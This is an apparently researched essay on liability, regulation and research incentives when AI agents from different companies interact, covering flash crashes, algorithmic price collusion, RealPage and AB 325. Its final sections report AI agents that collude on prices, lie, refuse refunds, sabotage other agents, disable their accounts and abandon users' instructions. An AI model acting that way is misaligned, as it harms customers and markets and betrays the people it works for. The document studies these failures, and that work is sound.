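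The cancellation rule was crude enough that the sale of a $40 share for $15 was cancelled but a sale for $20 was not. Traders had not known in advance what cutoff exchanges would use, and this made the crash worse. A firm that bought a collapsing share and sold something else to offset the risk could be left with only the sale if an exchange later cancelled the purchase. CFTC and SEC staff found that firms considered this danger when deciding whether to keep trading. Uncertainty about who would bear the losses had driven away some of the buyers the market needed, and the SEC approved more objective cancellation rules in September.

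The evidence that the reforms worked is mixed. The recovery after the five-second pause supports the idea of circuit breakers, but Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation, which they treated as tentative. Reports of trades in a large index fund had been arriving later and later, and once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label them as late. Prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Even if this explanation is wrong, a similar label would have helped the chocolate maker whose agent relied on a six-day-old price.

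No comparable crash has hit the whole US market since 2010, but this is only weak evidence that the rules work, because none had happened before 2010 either. On 24 August 2015 the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, and some of these probably made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares. The rule on broker checks did not stop Knight Capital's faulty trading software from losing about $460 million in 45 minutes in August 2012. But the SEC could fine Knight for its inadequate checks without working out how every other program had responded. The rules made some failures less damaging and gave regulators requirements they could enforce, and it is probably unrealistic to expect more of them.

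### Why high prices are usually legal without an agreement

American competition law generally forbids rival sellers from agreeing on prices, but it does not forbid a seller from charging a high price. Suppose two petrol stations are across the road from each other. Each owner knows that the other will match any price cut within minutes, so neither cuts. Their customers pay as much as if the owners had secretly agreed on a price, even though they made no agreement.

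In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner explained why courts would struggle to forbid silent coordination on prices. Although a judge can order two companies to stop meeting, a judge cannot sensibly order a company to ignore its competitor when setting prices. Most competition regimes therefore look for an agreement, or at least some contact, between the firms. This approach worked tolerably well while silent coordination was difficult, particularly in markets with more than a few sellers. Algorithms may make such coordination easier because they can watch rivals constantly and respond to every change.

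### Experiments with pricing algorithms

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would find such high prices by themselves. Two simulated sellers offered similar but not identical products and chose from 15 prices in each round. They could not communicate, and neither had any information about how the market worked. Each used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each price will be in each situation. After every round, the program corrects one entry:

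new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* × [profit + *δ* × best *Q*(*s*′)]

Here *s* is the pair of prices from the previous round, *p* is the price just charged, and *s*′ is the pair of prices that results. The program learns faster when *α* is larger, and *δ*, set at 0.95, determines how much future profit counts. Because *s* includes the rival's last price, the program can learn to respond to a price cut.

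The researchers measured collusion by how far profits rose above the competitive level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ would be 0 under perfect competition between the two sellers and 1 under perfect collusion. In most versions it was between 0.7 and 0.9. It fell to about 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, so adding competitors reduced collusion less than one might hope.

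To test whether the programs charged high prices only because they had failed to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. A threat of punishment therefore kept prices high, which is how economists expect collusion to work, although no one had programmed that threat.

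A serious limitation is that the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. With a new price every five minutes, 500,000 rounds would take nearly five years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face different rivals from those it had trained with.

Language models remove much of this delay. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let two GPT-4 pricing agents compete in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and profits and could leave notes for its later self. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit but were not told to collude. They soon charged more than the competitive price. Prices were highest when the instructions warned against undermining profitability, and somewhat lower when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases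 sales, though both are ordinary business advice. In their notes, the agents often planned to avoid a price war.

Real markets show a similar pattern. In a study of German petrol stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins in places with two or three stations rose only when all of them appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another form of coordination, in an experiment where language-model firms divided up a market by specialising in different products without communicating directly. It also cites work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents, which gives a platform another reason not to police its marketplace.

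### RealPage and California's AB 325

In the largest American case about pricing software, the evidence went beyond parallel prices. RealPage sold landlords software that recommended rents, partly from confidential data supplied by competing landlords. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in three of the state's metropolitan areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Because the landlords all had contracts with RealPage and it held their data, the plaintiffs could argue that it was the centre of a conspiracy, even if the landlords had never spoken to one another.

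In May 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement between RealPage and the Justice Department. RealPage agreed to stop using other landlords' confidential data to calculate rents and did not have to admit wrongdoing. In October another judge gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements with renters (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), acknowledged that the defendants deny the allegations and that the court has not decided who is right. Courts have still not decided how far the law on agreements reaches.

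Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 325 has applied to "common" pricing algorithms in any industry. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains that an algorithm is common if at least two parties use it and it uses competitors' data. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. New York regulated pricing algorithms slightly earlier, but only for residential rents.

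Lawyers disagree about how much AB 325 changes. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) treats the ban on coercion as a new ground for liability. Mondaq's *California passes broad limits on common pricing algorithms* (2025) suggests the law may in practice forbid little that was not already illegal. The law may help plaintiffs most by changing procedure, since a complaint alleging a conspiracy no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Such facts are very hard to provide when the only visible evidence is that prices moved together. It is unclear whether federal courts will apply this easier standard.

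Neither RealPage nor AB 325 would help customers of the two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study. Each seller had its own program, used no confidential data and coerced nobody. A court would know who had charged the high prices but would have no agreement to punish, so better attribution would not close this gap in what the law prohibits. If both sellers used the same language model and gave it each other's public prices, the model might count as a common algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to show conspiracy or coercion.

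### Why the stock market was easier to regulate

All E-mini trading took place on one platform, so the CME could stop all the programs at once, including those whose owners had never heard of one another. The stock market was more fragmented, but the SEC could coordinate the exchanges. In an open setting, nobody has comparable control over all the interacting systems.

Regulators also had access to common records. For each E-mini trade, the CME gave the CFTC the accounts of the buyer and the seller. The SEC gathered price and volume data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), and the two agencies published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash. By contrast, companies whose agents interact in an open setting have no general duty to combine their logs.

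The harm was also easy to recognise. One cent was obviously the wrong price for an Accenture share, so a rule could refer directly to the recent price. Algorithmic collusion is much harder to measure because the competitive price has to be estimated from costs and demand. Researchers know that price in a simulation because they wrote the equations, but a regulator looking at two real sellers may be unable to tell whether high prices reflect collusion, high costs or an unusually popular product. Some failures of AI agents will be easy to measure and others hard. Overpaying for cocoa can be measured against a market price, but a hospital's extra order of antibiotics may look reasonable until another clinic runs out.

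Finally, an experienced regulator already had power over the firms involved. *The US Equity Markets*, a later plan from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, made 26 proposals for reform, and the SEC could carry out all but three without new legislation. Regulators could even make firms name people behind their algorithms. An SEC notice describes a proposal by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, that firms register the staff mainly responsible for designing automated trading strategies. Competition authorities also have broad powers, but they generally have to prove that somebody broke the law before they can change how a market works.

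RealPage fits this comparison fairly well. It linked the landlords and held their data, so the authorities had a company they could bind and records they could examine. Open settings for AI agents usually lack both, and whether a suitable regulator exists depends on the industry. Federated settings are more promising because a marketplace operator could play the role that the CME played in 2010.

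These precedents count against the claim that unclear responsibility by itself prevents effective regulation. Regulators limited the damage from flash crashes while experts still disagreed about the cause, and competition law is hard to apply to independent pricing algorithms even when everyone knows which company uses each one. But the stock market had exchanges, reporting duties and a regulator long before the 2010 flash crash. Somebody would have to build much of this infrastructure for open settings, and uncertainty about who is responsible could make companies less willing to pay for it.

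### Who did the research

Rulemaking sometimes came before research. The SEC proposed the broker checks before the crash, and the first circuit breakers arrived before the final report. CFTC staff and contractors did much of the early analysis, and the joint report drew on a preliminary version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper. University researchers such as Aldrich and colleagues later challenged the official case against Sarao using data bought from the exchange. Trading firms mainly contributed interviews and records. Waddell & Reed, for instance, gave two academics, Menkveld and Yueshen, data on its trades.

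Research on pricing algorithms came well before the rules. Calvano and colleagues published five years before California passed AB 325. Most of the work came from universities, but some came from companies. In 1999, Jeffrey Kephart of IBM was studying how automated sellers might set off price wars. No rule required this research at the time, and IBM hoped to sell software for electronic commerce.

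Outsiders could do this work because they could get the data or simulate a market themselves. Exchanges sell detailed trading records, and anyone can program two simulated sellers. University researchers can also put publicly available AI agents into a simulated market, as Fish and colleagues did. But they have much less access to records of how different companies' agents interact in real use, so they still depend on the companies to study that.

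## How liability and regulation change what companies research

If outsiders cannot get records of how different companies' agents interact, the companies themselves must do much of the research, and they need a reason to pay for it. Delaney and colleagues assume that regulation, including liability, is one such reason. A short calculation shows when the prospect of a lawsuit makes a research project worth paying for. Economists have also measured how research in other industries changed when liability rose or fell.

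### What a research project is worth to one company

Suppose X could spend $300,000 studying how its purchasing agent handles prices from other companies' search agents. The study would cut the chance of a loss like the chocolate maker's $9 million from 10% to 5%. That lowers the expected loss by 5% of $9 million, or $450,000, which is more than the study costs, so society as a whole gains.

X cares about its own savings. If liability is its only motive, it funds the research when

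*q* × *s* × Δ*p* × *H* > *c*

Here *q* is the probability that X is held liable if the loss happens, *s* is the share of the loss that X must then pay, Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of the loss, *H* is the size of the loss and *c* is the cost of the research.

Under strict liability, X pays whether or not it was careless. If X bears the whole loss, funding the study saves it *q* × $450,000, which covers the study's cost only if *q* is above two-thirds. If X, Y and Z split the loss equally, X saves at most $150,000. This is less than the study costs, so X does not fund it even if it is certain to pay its share of the loss.

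Many things besides missing records lower *q*. The victim has to notice the loss, find X, decide that suing is worthwhile and win. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount, even if responsibility were clear. Haykel also notes that the makers of self-driving cars escaped all liability in most crash cases. No American jury held Tesla liable for a crash involving its Autopilot until August 2025.

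The example understates X's incentive to fund the study because it counts only one possible loss. If ten customers each face the same risk, one study protects all of them, and X saves up to $1.5 million at a one-third share. X then funds the study if *q* is above one-fifth. A developer with thousands of customers could justify a lot of research at a much lower *q*. Shared liability is therefore most likely to discourage research that is expensive or that concerns rare failures affecting few customers.

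X, Y and Z could also each pay $100,000 and save up to $150,000. But they would have to know in advance that their agents would interact, and rival developers could use the published results for free.

### Free riding in teams

The trouble with the one-third share is an example of a general problem that the economist Bengt Holmstrom analysed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), where people produce something together and share the proceeds. As Border (2004) explains in lecture notes of the same title, nobody can observe how much effort each member makes, only what the team produces. Suppose three partners split their profits equally. If one of them does $300,000 worth of extra work that raises profits by $450,000, she gets $150,000 back, so she doesn't do it. A different split won't solve this, because the shares have to add up to one, and giving one partner everything would give her the right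 incentive but leave the other two with none.

Holmstrom's solution does not balance the budget, meaning the members' rewards need not add up to what the team produced. For example, everyone could lose their pay if output falls below a target, and an outside owner would keep the money. According to Rasmusen (1987, *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*), this works for people who care only about average gains, but not generally for people who dislike risk.

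Under strict liability, companies' payments for a shared loss add up to the loss itself. X, Y and Z pay $9 million between them, so at least two of them pay less than the harm their own research could prevent. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, show the same effect with two firms that dump waste in one landfill. Each extra tonne does more damage than the last, and the firms share the clean-up bill in proportion to what they dumped. A firm that dumps more raises the other firm's bill as well as its own, so both dump too much. The result is the same whether or not the victim can collect the full amount from one firm, as long as both can pay.

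Kornhauser and Revesz also describe a remedy from the economists Miceli and Segerson that resembles Holmstrom's. Each firm pays for all the additional damage it caused, even if the payments come to more than the total damage. In the original cocoa case, all three companies were necessary for the loss, so each would pay $9 million. The chocolate maker would receive $9 million, and the other $18 million would have to go elsewhere, perhaps to the state. Courts do not normally do this. As Golding (1982) notes in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, victims usually cannot recover more than they lost. A regulator has more freedom, because the fines it imposes on several companies do not have to add up to the amount of the harm.

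### How a standard of care restores the incentive

Negligence law changes the calculation because a company that took reasonable care pays nothing, even if a loss occurs. Suppose courts regard the $300,000 study as part of reasonable care, and Y and Z have already done what the law expects of them. If X skips the study, there is a 10% chance of a loss, and X owes the full $9 million if it occurs because X is the only careless company. If X does the study, it owes nothing, although a 5% chance of a loss remains. The study therefore saves X an expected *q* × $900,000, so X funds it if *q* is above one-third.

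| Rule | Most that X can save | When X funds the study |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, X pays the whole loss | $450,000 | *q* above 2/3 |
| Strict liability, X pays a third | $150,000 | Never |
| Negligence, a careless X pays the whole loss | $900,000 | *q* above 1/3 |
| Negligence, a careless X pays a third | $300,000 | Never |
| Negligence, a careless X pays only for losses the study would have prevented | $450,000 | *q* above 2/3 |

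The fourth row could apply where each company owes only its own share. If a court divides the loss by each agent's contribution rather than by fault, a careless X pays $3 million, and the chocolate maker cannot recover the other $6 million from Y and Z, which were careful. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that this rule gives companies too little reason to take care. The fifth row shows that even a clear duty helps less if X can avoid paying for losses that would have happened anyway.

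In *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, Landes and Posner (1980) extended the analysis to several companies that may all be careless. Golding restates their result and proves a version for two parties. In that version, if courts set the standard of care at the right level, both parties meet it, regardless of how the court would divide the damages between them.

Suppose each of the cocoa companies has its own $300,000 study that removes five percentage points of risk. The chance of a loss is 20% if nobody does a study and 5% if all three do. If all three skip their studies, they face an expected bill of $1.8 million, or $600,000 each, and any of them can avoid its share by doing its study. If two skip their studies, they face $675,000 each. If only one does, it faces $900,000. However the bill is split, at least one company that skipped its study expects to owe more than the study costs, so it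 has a reason to do the study.

This result considerably weakens Delaney and colleagues' argument in one common case, where everyone knows what happened and only the shares of responsibility are in dispute. A company then still has good reason to do the research, as long as the law clearly requires it. Uncertainty about shares weakens this incentive much more under strict liability, where companies must pay even if they were careful.

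But the result depends on several assumptions. Courts must know how much care is worthwhile and be able to see whether each company took it. Victims must sue and win whenever a company was careless, and that company must be able to pay the full bill. The companies must also care only about their average costs. Disputes over each company's share of liability don't affect these assumptions, but missing records undermine them, because a court cannot see who was careful and some victims cannot prove their case. Nobody currently knows what good testing of interacting agents looks like, so courts also cannot set a sensible standard.

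Partial proof can also leave companies waiting for one another. Suppose that, because of missing logs, the victim of carelessness recovers everything 40% of the time and nothing otherwise. If Y and Z have done their studies, X avoids an expected $360,000 by doing its own, which is enough to justify the study. If neither has, X avoids only $240,000, which isn't enough. Either all three companies do the research or none does, and in both cases each is acting sensibly given what the others do.

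Joint and several liability helps with some problems of proof. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two equally responsible companies, with a 50% chance of winning against each. If the chances are independent, the victim expects $75 under joint and several liability, because winning against either company recovers the full amount. If each company owes only its own half, the victim expects $50. But if the same missing record would defeat both claims, the victim expects $50 under either rule. Claims about interacting agents may often fail together, since one gap in the logs can hide the whole sequence of events.

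The rule for dividing damages matters again when companies know more than the court. Landes and Posner thought that adding uncertainty would not affect their basic point, but Golding found that this is true only if courts and companies have equivalent information. When companies know more about their own care, letting a company that has paid damages recover part of the money from the others can work better than leaving the full amount with whichever company the victim sued. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989) had earlier concluded, in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, that several of the rules courts use to divide damages are inefficient. AI companies know far more about their agents than judges do, so how courts divide damages probably affects research to some extent.

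### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem and showed that companies with too few assets have too little reason to take care. If Y has $200,000, a 10% chance of a $9 million claim costs it at most $20,000 in expectation, so it will not spend $300,000 to avoid the claim. Even if *q* is 1, X needs more than $3 million in assets before the negligence rule in the example makes the study worthwhile, and more than $6 million under strict liability for the whole loss.

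A rich company can become more careful when its partners are poor. Under joint and several liability, if Y and Z can't pay anything, X's share of the loss rises from a third to the whole, and X now funds the study if *q* is above two-thirds.

This does not work if X is only moderately rich. Suppose X has $5 million and a different research project would reduce the loss from $9 million to $6 million. If X owes only its own third, the project cuts its bill from $3 million to $2 million. If X also has to cover its penniless partners' shares, it goes bankrupt either way and gains nothing from the research. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, since one company's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. They conclude that neither rule is always better.

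### When research makes a company easier to blame

Research can reduce risk, but as Delaney and colleagues warn, a study can also become evidence against the company that paid for it.

Suppose that if a loss occurs, X has an 80% chance of having to pay all of it. Before the study, its expected liability is $720,000. The study halves the risk, so if nothing else changes, X saves $360,000 and funds it. But the study also leaves a report in X's files that describes the remaining danger. If that report makes X certain to have to pay for any loss, its expected liability after the study is $450,000. X then saves only $270,000, so it does not fund the study. A study that halves the risk but doubles the chance of paying does not reduce expected liability.

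Makers of medical devices face a similar problem when they redesign a product, because a new design may suggest that the old one was defective. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was a defendant in a mass lawsuit over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon after a lawsuit ended, regardless of its length, which suggests that firms were waiting for the case to finish and not just for better technology. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that they worried about redesigns being used as evidence.

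Research did not slow down during the lawsuits. Defendants filed more patents, and a larger share of them concerned safety. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits also had fewer reports of injury and death, but this is weak evidence that they were safer, because there is no data on how often doctors used each one. In this industry, at least, fear of creating evidence delayed products much more than it discouraged research.

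Galasso and Luo found clearer evidence that information affects the chance of a lawsuit. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let makers of about 100 types of medical device file some reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database that the public could not see, and firms filed 5.8 million reports this way. More public reports about a device made a lawsuit more likely, but more hidden reports did not. A company that discovers a danger therefore has a legal reason to keep it quiet. Partly to keep fear of lawsuits from discouraging disclosure, US law generally keeps mandatory device reports out of civil lawsuits.

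Courts can penalise ignorance instead of knowledge by asking what a company should have known. Once it is normal practice to test how agents from different companies interact, a company that skipped the tests will be in a worse position than one that ran them. Publishing a discovery can expose a company and all its rivals to more liability under the EU's new product liability directive, because once a paper has described a defect, manufacturers can no longer argue that it was beyond scientific knowledge.

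### Liability and research in other industries

The best-known estimate of how liability affects research comes from *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, by Viscusi and Moore (1993). They used data on large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s and measured liability by what firms spent on liability insurance. At the average level, liability costs raised the intensity of research and development by 15%. The effect was positive at low to moderate levels of liability and negative at very high ones. It was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if firms were responding to claims about defective designs.

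This comparison between firms cannot fully establish cause and effect, because a firm that does a lot of research may sell more unusual products, and insurers may charge more to cover them. Changes in the law provide a better test.

In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) studied limits that some American states placed between 1985 and 2005 on what patients could recover for pain and suffering. These limits reduced doctors' liability. Where they applied, patents on medical instruments fell by about 14%, mostly after five years. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and close to zero in dentistry and optics. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general decline in invention is an unlikely explanation.

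The limits protected doctors, not the companies that made the instruments. Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that reduces the risk of a bad outcome, and that inventors respond to this demand. Demand for such equipment falls when doctors are less afraid of being sued. If something similar is true of AI agents, holding the hospital group or the wholesaler responsible could lead developers to do more safety research even if nobody sues them. The hospital group would ask for a purchasing agent that behaves well around pricing agents, and would pay more for it.

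Medical implants show how liability can instead reduce research. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, a large chemical company that had supplied one of the materials. Other suppliers concluded that selling to any implant maker risked similar lawsuits, and many stopped. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared implant patents with patents on other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits. Patents on the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990.

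American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. Patents on the materials themselves did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were such a small part of the suppliers' business that they could leave the implant market without changing their research. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents recovered gradually, starting four or five years later.

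Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI, where large companies supply many start-ups that could go bankrupt after a big claim. A developer whose general-purpose model runs inside hundreds of small firms' agents is in roughly DuPont's position. If it expects to pay for any harm those agents cause together, it may stop serving the riskiest uses instead of studying them. The simple model omits this option, since X could only do the research or accept the risk.

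These results support the assumption that liability affects research, and they mostly suggest that more liability leads to more research when liability is at ordinary levels. But they concern physical injuries from products or treatments, where the patient can usually identify the maker or doctor. Most of them also count all R&D or all patents, not safety research in particular. They provide little evidence about how much research a company does when victims cannot identify it, so the model is still the best guide to that.

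### When a regulator requires the research

A preventive rule can require a company to do research however likely the company thinks a lawsuit is. Since 1976, US law has required FDA approval for the riskiest new medical devices, such as pacemakers. To get it, a company has to submit scientific evidence, including clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective. Galasso and Luo count 888 original applications for this approval between 1995 and 2020. Similarly, if X expects to make $2 million from selling its agent and cannot sell it without a $300,000 study, it pays for the study even if *q* is zero.

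Most new devices took an easier route, which received nearly 87,000 applications in the same period. That route requires a company to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The amount of research a rule produces therefore depends heavily on what evidence regulators accept as sufficient. If a developer could get approval for a purchasing agent by showing that it resembles last year's version, the developer would learn little about how the agent behaves around new pricing agents.

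Regulation can also replace liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally could not use state law to challenge medical device designs that the FDA had fully reviewed, and lawsuits over those devices fell. Replacing lawsuits with required studies is reasonable if the studies are good. It would be risky for interacting agents, because regulators do not yet know which studies to require.

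According to Galasso and Luo's summary, the economists Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that firms facing environmental standards spent more on R&D but did not necessarily patent more. Some of that spending may have gone into finding the cheapest way to meet the standards.

### Other reasons to do the research

Liability has to cover only the part of a study's cost that commercial benefits do not. If the study also earns X an extra $200,000 by making its agent more attractive to customers, liability has to cover only the remaining $100,000. X then funds the study at a one-third share if *q* is above two-thirds. If the commercial benefit is more than $300,000, as it may be for much research on miscoordination, X funds the study regardless of liability. If the study would end profitable collusion, the commercial benefit is negative, and liability has to cover the lost profit as well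 as the cost of the study.

Companies will do more research when they expect to sell more, and sometimes when they expect to pay less in court. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein of three American policies that encouraged the use of existing vaccines. One of the policies protected manufacturers from lawsuits over certain childhood vaccines. Clinical trials of new vaccines then rose to about two and a half times their earlier level.

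Unlike damages divided by a court, the sales that companies lose through a damaged reputation don't have to add up to the harm. A court divides $9 million among three companies, but customers can leave all three. Reputation can therefore avoid the free-rider problem in much the same way as Holmstrom's scheme. For example, Galasso and Luo found in earlier work on CT scanners that the whole industry innovated more, especially on features that reduce radiation, after the media covered accidents in which patients received too much of it. This counts somewhat against Delaney and colleagues' suggestion that companies suffer less when they share the blame. But reputation has this effect only if customers at least know what type of product was involved, and a clinic that runs out of antibiotics may not know that AI agents were involved.

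Some staff may want to do the research regardless of profit. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They left such values out of their analysis because it was unclear which research topics these values would favour and because profit may matter more as the sums grow. They suspected that Anthropic's many papers on how models work internally owed more to its history than to incentives that all companies share. Some companies may well fund research because of their values when liability gives them no reason to, but a small firm that sells a price-search agent may have no such motive.

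Clearer responsibility affects whether companies pursue research projects that are close to breaking even. It makes no difference if customers already want the research, or if the research costs far more than any company could save by doing it.

### When uncertainty makes companies more careful

Legal uncertainty can make companies more cautious, as their advisers often say, which seems to contradict the whole argument. In 1984 John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed that uncertainty about exactly how much care the law requires can have this effect. The same effect appears in Golding's model, in which courts misjudge how careful a company was. If the errors are small, a company that only just meets the right standard has a reason to take more care, because doing so lowers the chance that a court will wrongly find it negligent.

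Suppose X can buy a basic study for $300,000, which cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, or a thorough one for $450,000, which cuts it to 4%. The thorough study costs $150,000 more and prevents another $90,000 of expected loss. But X thinks that after a loss, a court would be 50% likely to find it negligent if it had done the basic study and 10% likely if it had done the thorough one. The thorough study therefore lowers X's expected liability from $225,000 to $36,000, so X buys it. Because X is uncertain about the legal standard, it does more research than the reduction in risk would justify.

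Uncertainty about who was involved can remove the incentive to do research. If a victim can trace the loss to X only 30% of the time, whatever X does, then X expects to pay $270,000 with no study. That is less than the cost of even the basic study, so X does nothing. When the standard is uncertain, companies respond by doing more research because it improves their chances in court. Research doesn't improve those chances in the same way when records are missing or nobody can connect an agent to a business, so this kind of uncertainty makes every kind of care less valuable to companies.

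Even a company that becomes more cautious may not do more research. X could bar its agent from dealing with agents from companies it has no contract with, which is much cheaper than studying how purchasing agents behave when they meet unfamiliar search agents.

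## What AI companies have researched, and what happened after the Hugging Face incident

In 2024, AI companies published less about failures of interacting agents than about other safety topics, as one would expect if unclear responsibility discourages research. By late 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published work on the subject, although nobody had settled who is responsible when several companies' agents cause harm together. OpenAI did part of its work after its own agents broke into another company's systems.

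### The 2024 count

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to the topic that fit it best.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 |
| How models work internally | 19 |
| Robustness in unusual situations | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
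| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues counted relevant papers that a company published on its website. They also counted relevant papers whose first author worked at one of the companies, if a program found them in an online archive by searching titles for certain safety terms. Their first count left out some relevant papers because of faulty code, and they finished a corrected version in September 2024.

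These rules excluded relevant work at DeepMind, including Melting Pot, a set of test scenarios that measures tendencies such as cooperation among several agents. The first version came out in 2021, before the period began, and the title of the 2023 version contained none of the search terms. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. Senior figures from Anthropic and DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research in this area. Delaney and colleagues mention all of this and accept that their count of zero understates what the companies were doing.

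Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, called paper counts crude because they ignore quality. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, who studied the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, estimated that the data missed about half of the company's papers on that topic. Delaney replied that neither search had found the missing papers, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. That is a fair reason to leave them out, but a search with gaps that large on a popular topic could easily miss all the papers on a rare one.

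Even a perfect search would have found too few papers to support a strong conclusion. If one in fifty of the companies' safety papers were about multi-agent failures, a random sample of 80 would still have about a 20% chance of including none of them (0.98^80 ≈ 0.2).

Control research, which looks for ways to limit the damage a model can do even if it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes, is the other topic in the table with no company papers. Responsibility for it is fairly clear, since one developer made the model. But the idea was new, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly presented as control research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the company was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs, which is a form of control. So a topic can go from no papers to serious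 investment in two years without any change in who is responsible.

Interacting agents were also rare between 2022 and mid-2024. Few customers needed agents that worked well with other companies' agents, and interacting agents had harmed hardly anyone, so the count would probably have been close to zero even if the law had been clear. A better test is what companies did after agents became common, while responsibility was still unclear.

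### Later work by the companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and Rosenblat, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six universities. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once models are in use, such as bias. Failures between different companies' agents also mostly appear in use, so companies with these priorities would tend to neglect them even if everyone knew who was liable for them.

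Google DeepMind's recent work is largely about how to organise agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) discusses markets in which agents trade with one another, and how far to separate these markets from the human economy so that trouble among agents does not spread. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), from some of the same researchers, treats handing a task to another agent as a transfer of authority and responsibility, with clear roles and limits. Under this approach, X's agent in the cocoa case would have told Y's agent how recent the price had to be, and Y's agent would have accepted the job on those terms or refused it. Both papers propose designs without testing them on agents in use. Still, Google DeepMind has published ideas for making responsibility clearer, even though it supposedly gains from leaving it unclear.

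One of the few multi-agent tests in companies' safety reports, the simulation of competing vending-machine businesses, has already revealed a problem. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, Claude lied, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels in the simulation. A test of a single agent could not have revealed the cartels. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to the training against exploitation, together with training on business tasks. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Claude Opus 4.8.

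### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers a much wider range of situations. In one experiment, three copies of the same Claude model had instructions to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work and disable their accounts.

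How these conflicts ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unresolved when time ran out.

Agents that reach a truce may still disappoint their users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest over which version of the program performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language. If three companies had run these agents for three customers, two customers would have paid for work that their agents had agreed not to do, and it is not obvious which company they should complain to.

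Anthropic also tested how agents set prices when between three and eight of them sold goods that cost them all the same, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. Agents that could talk privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Such silent coordination is hard to forbid under competition law.

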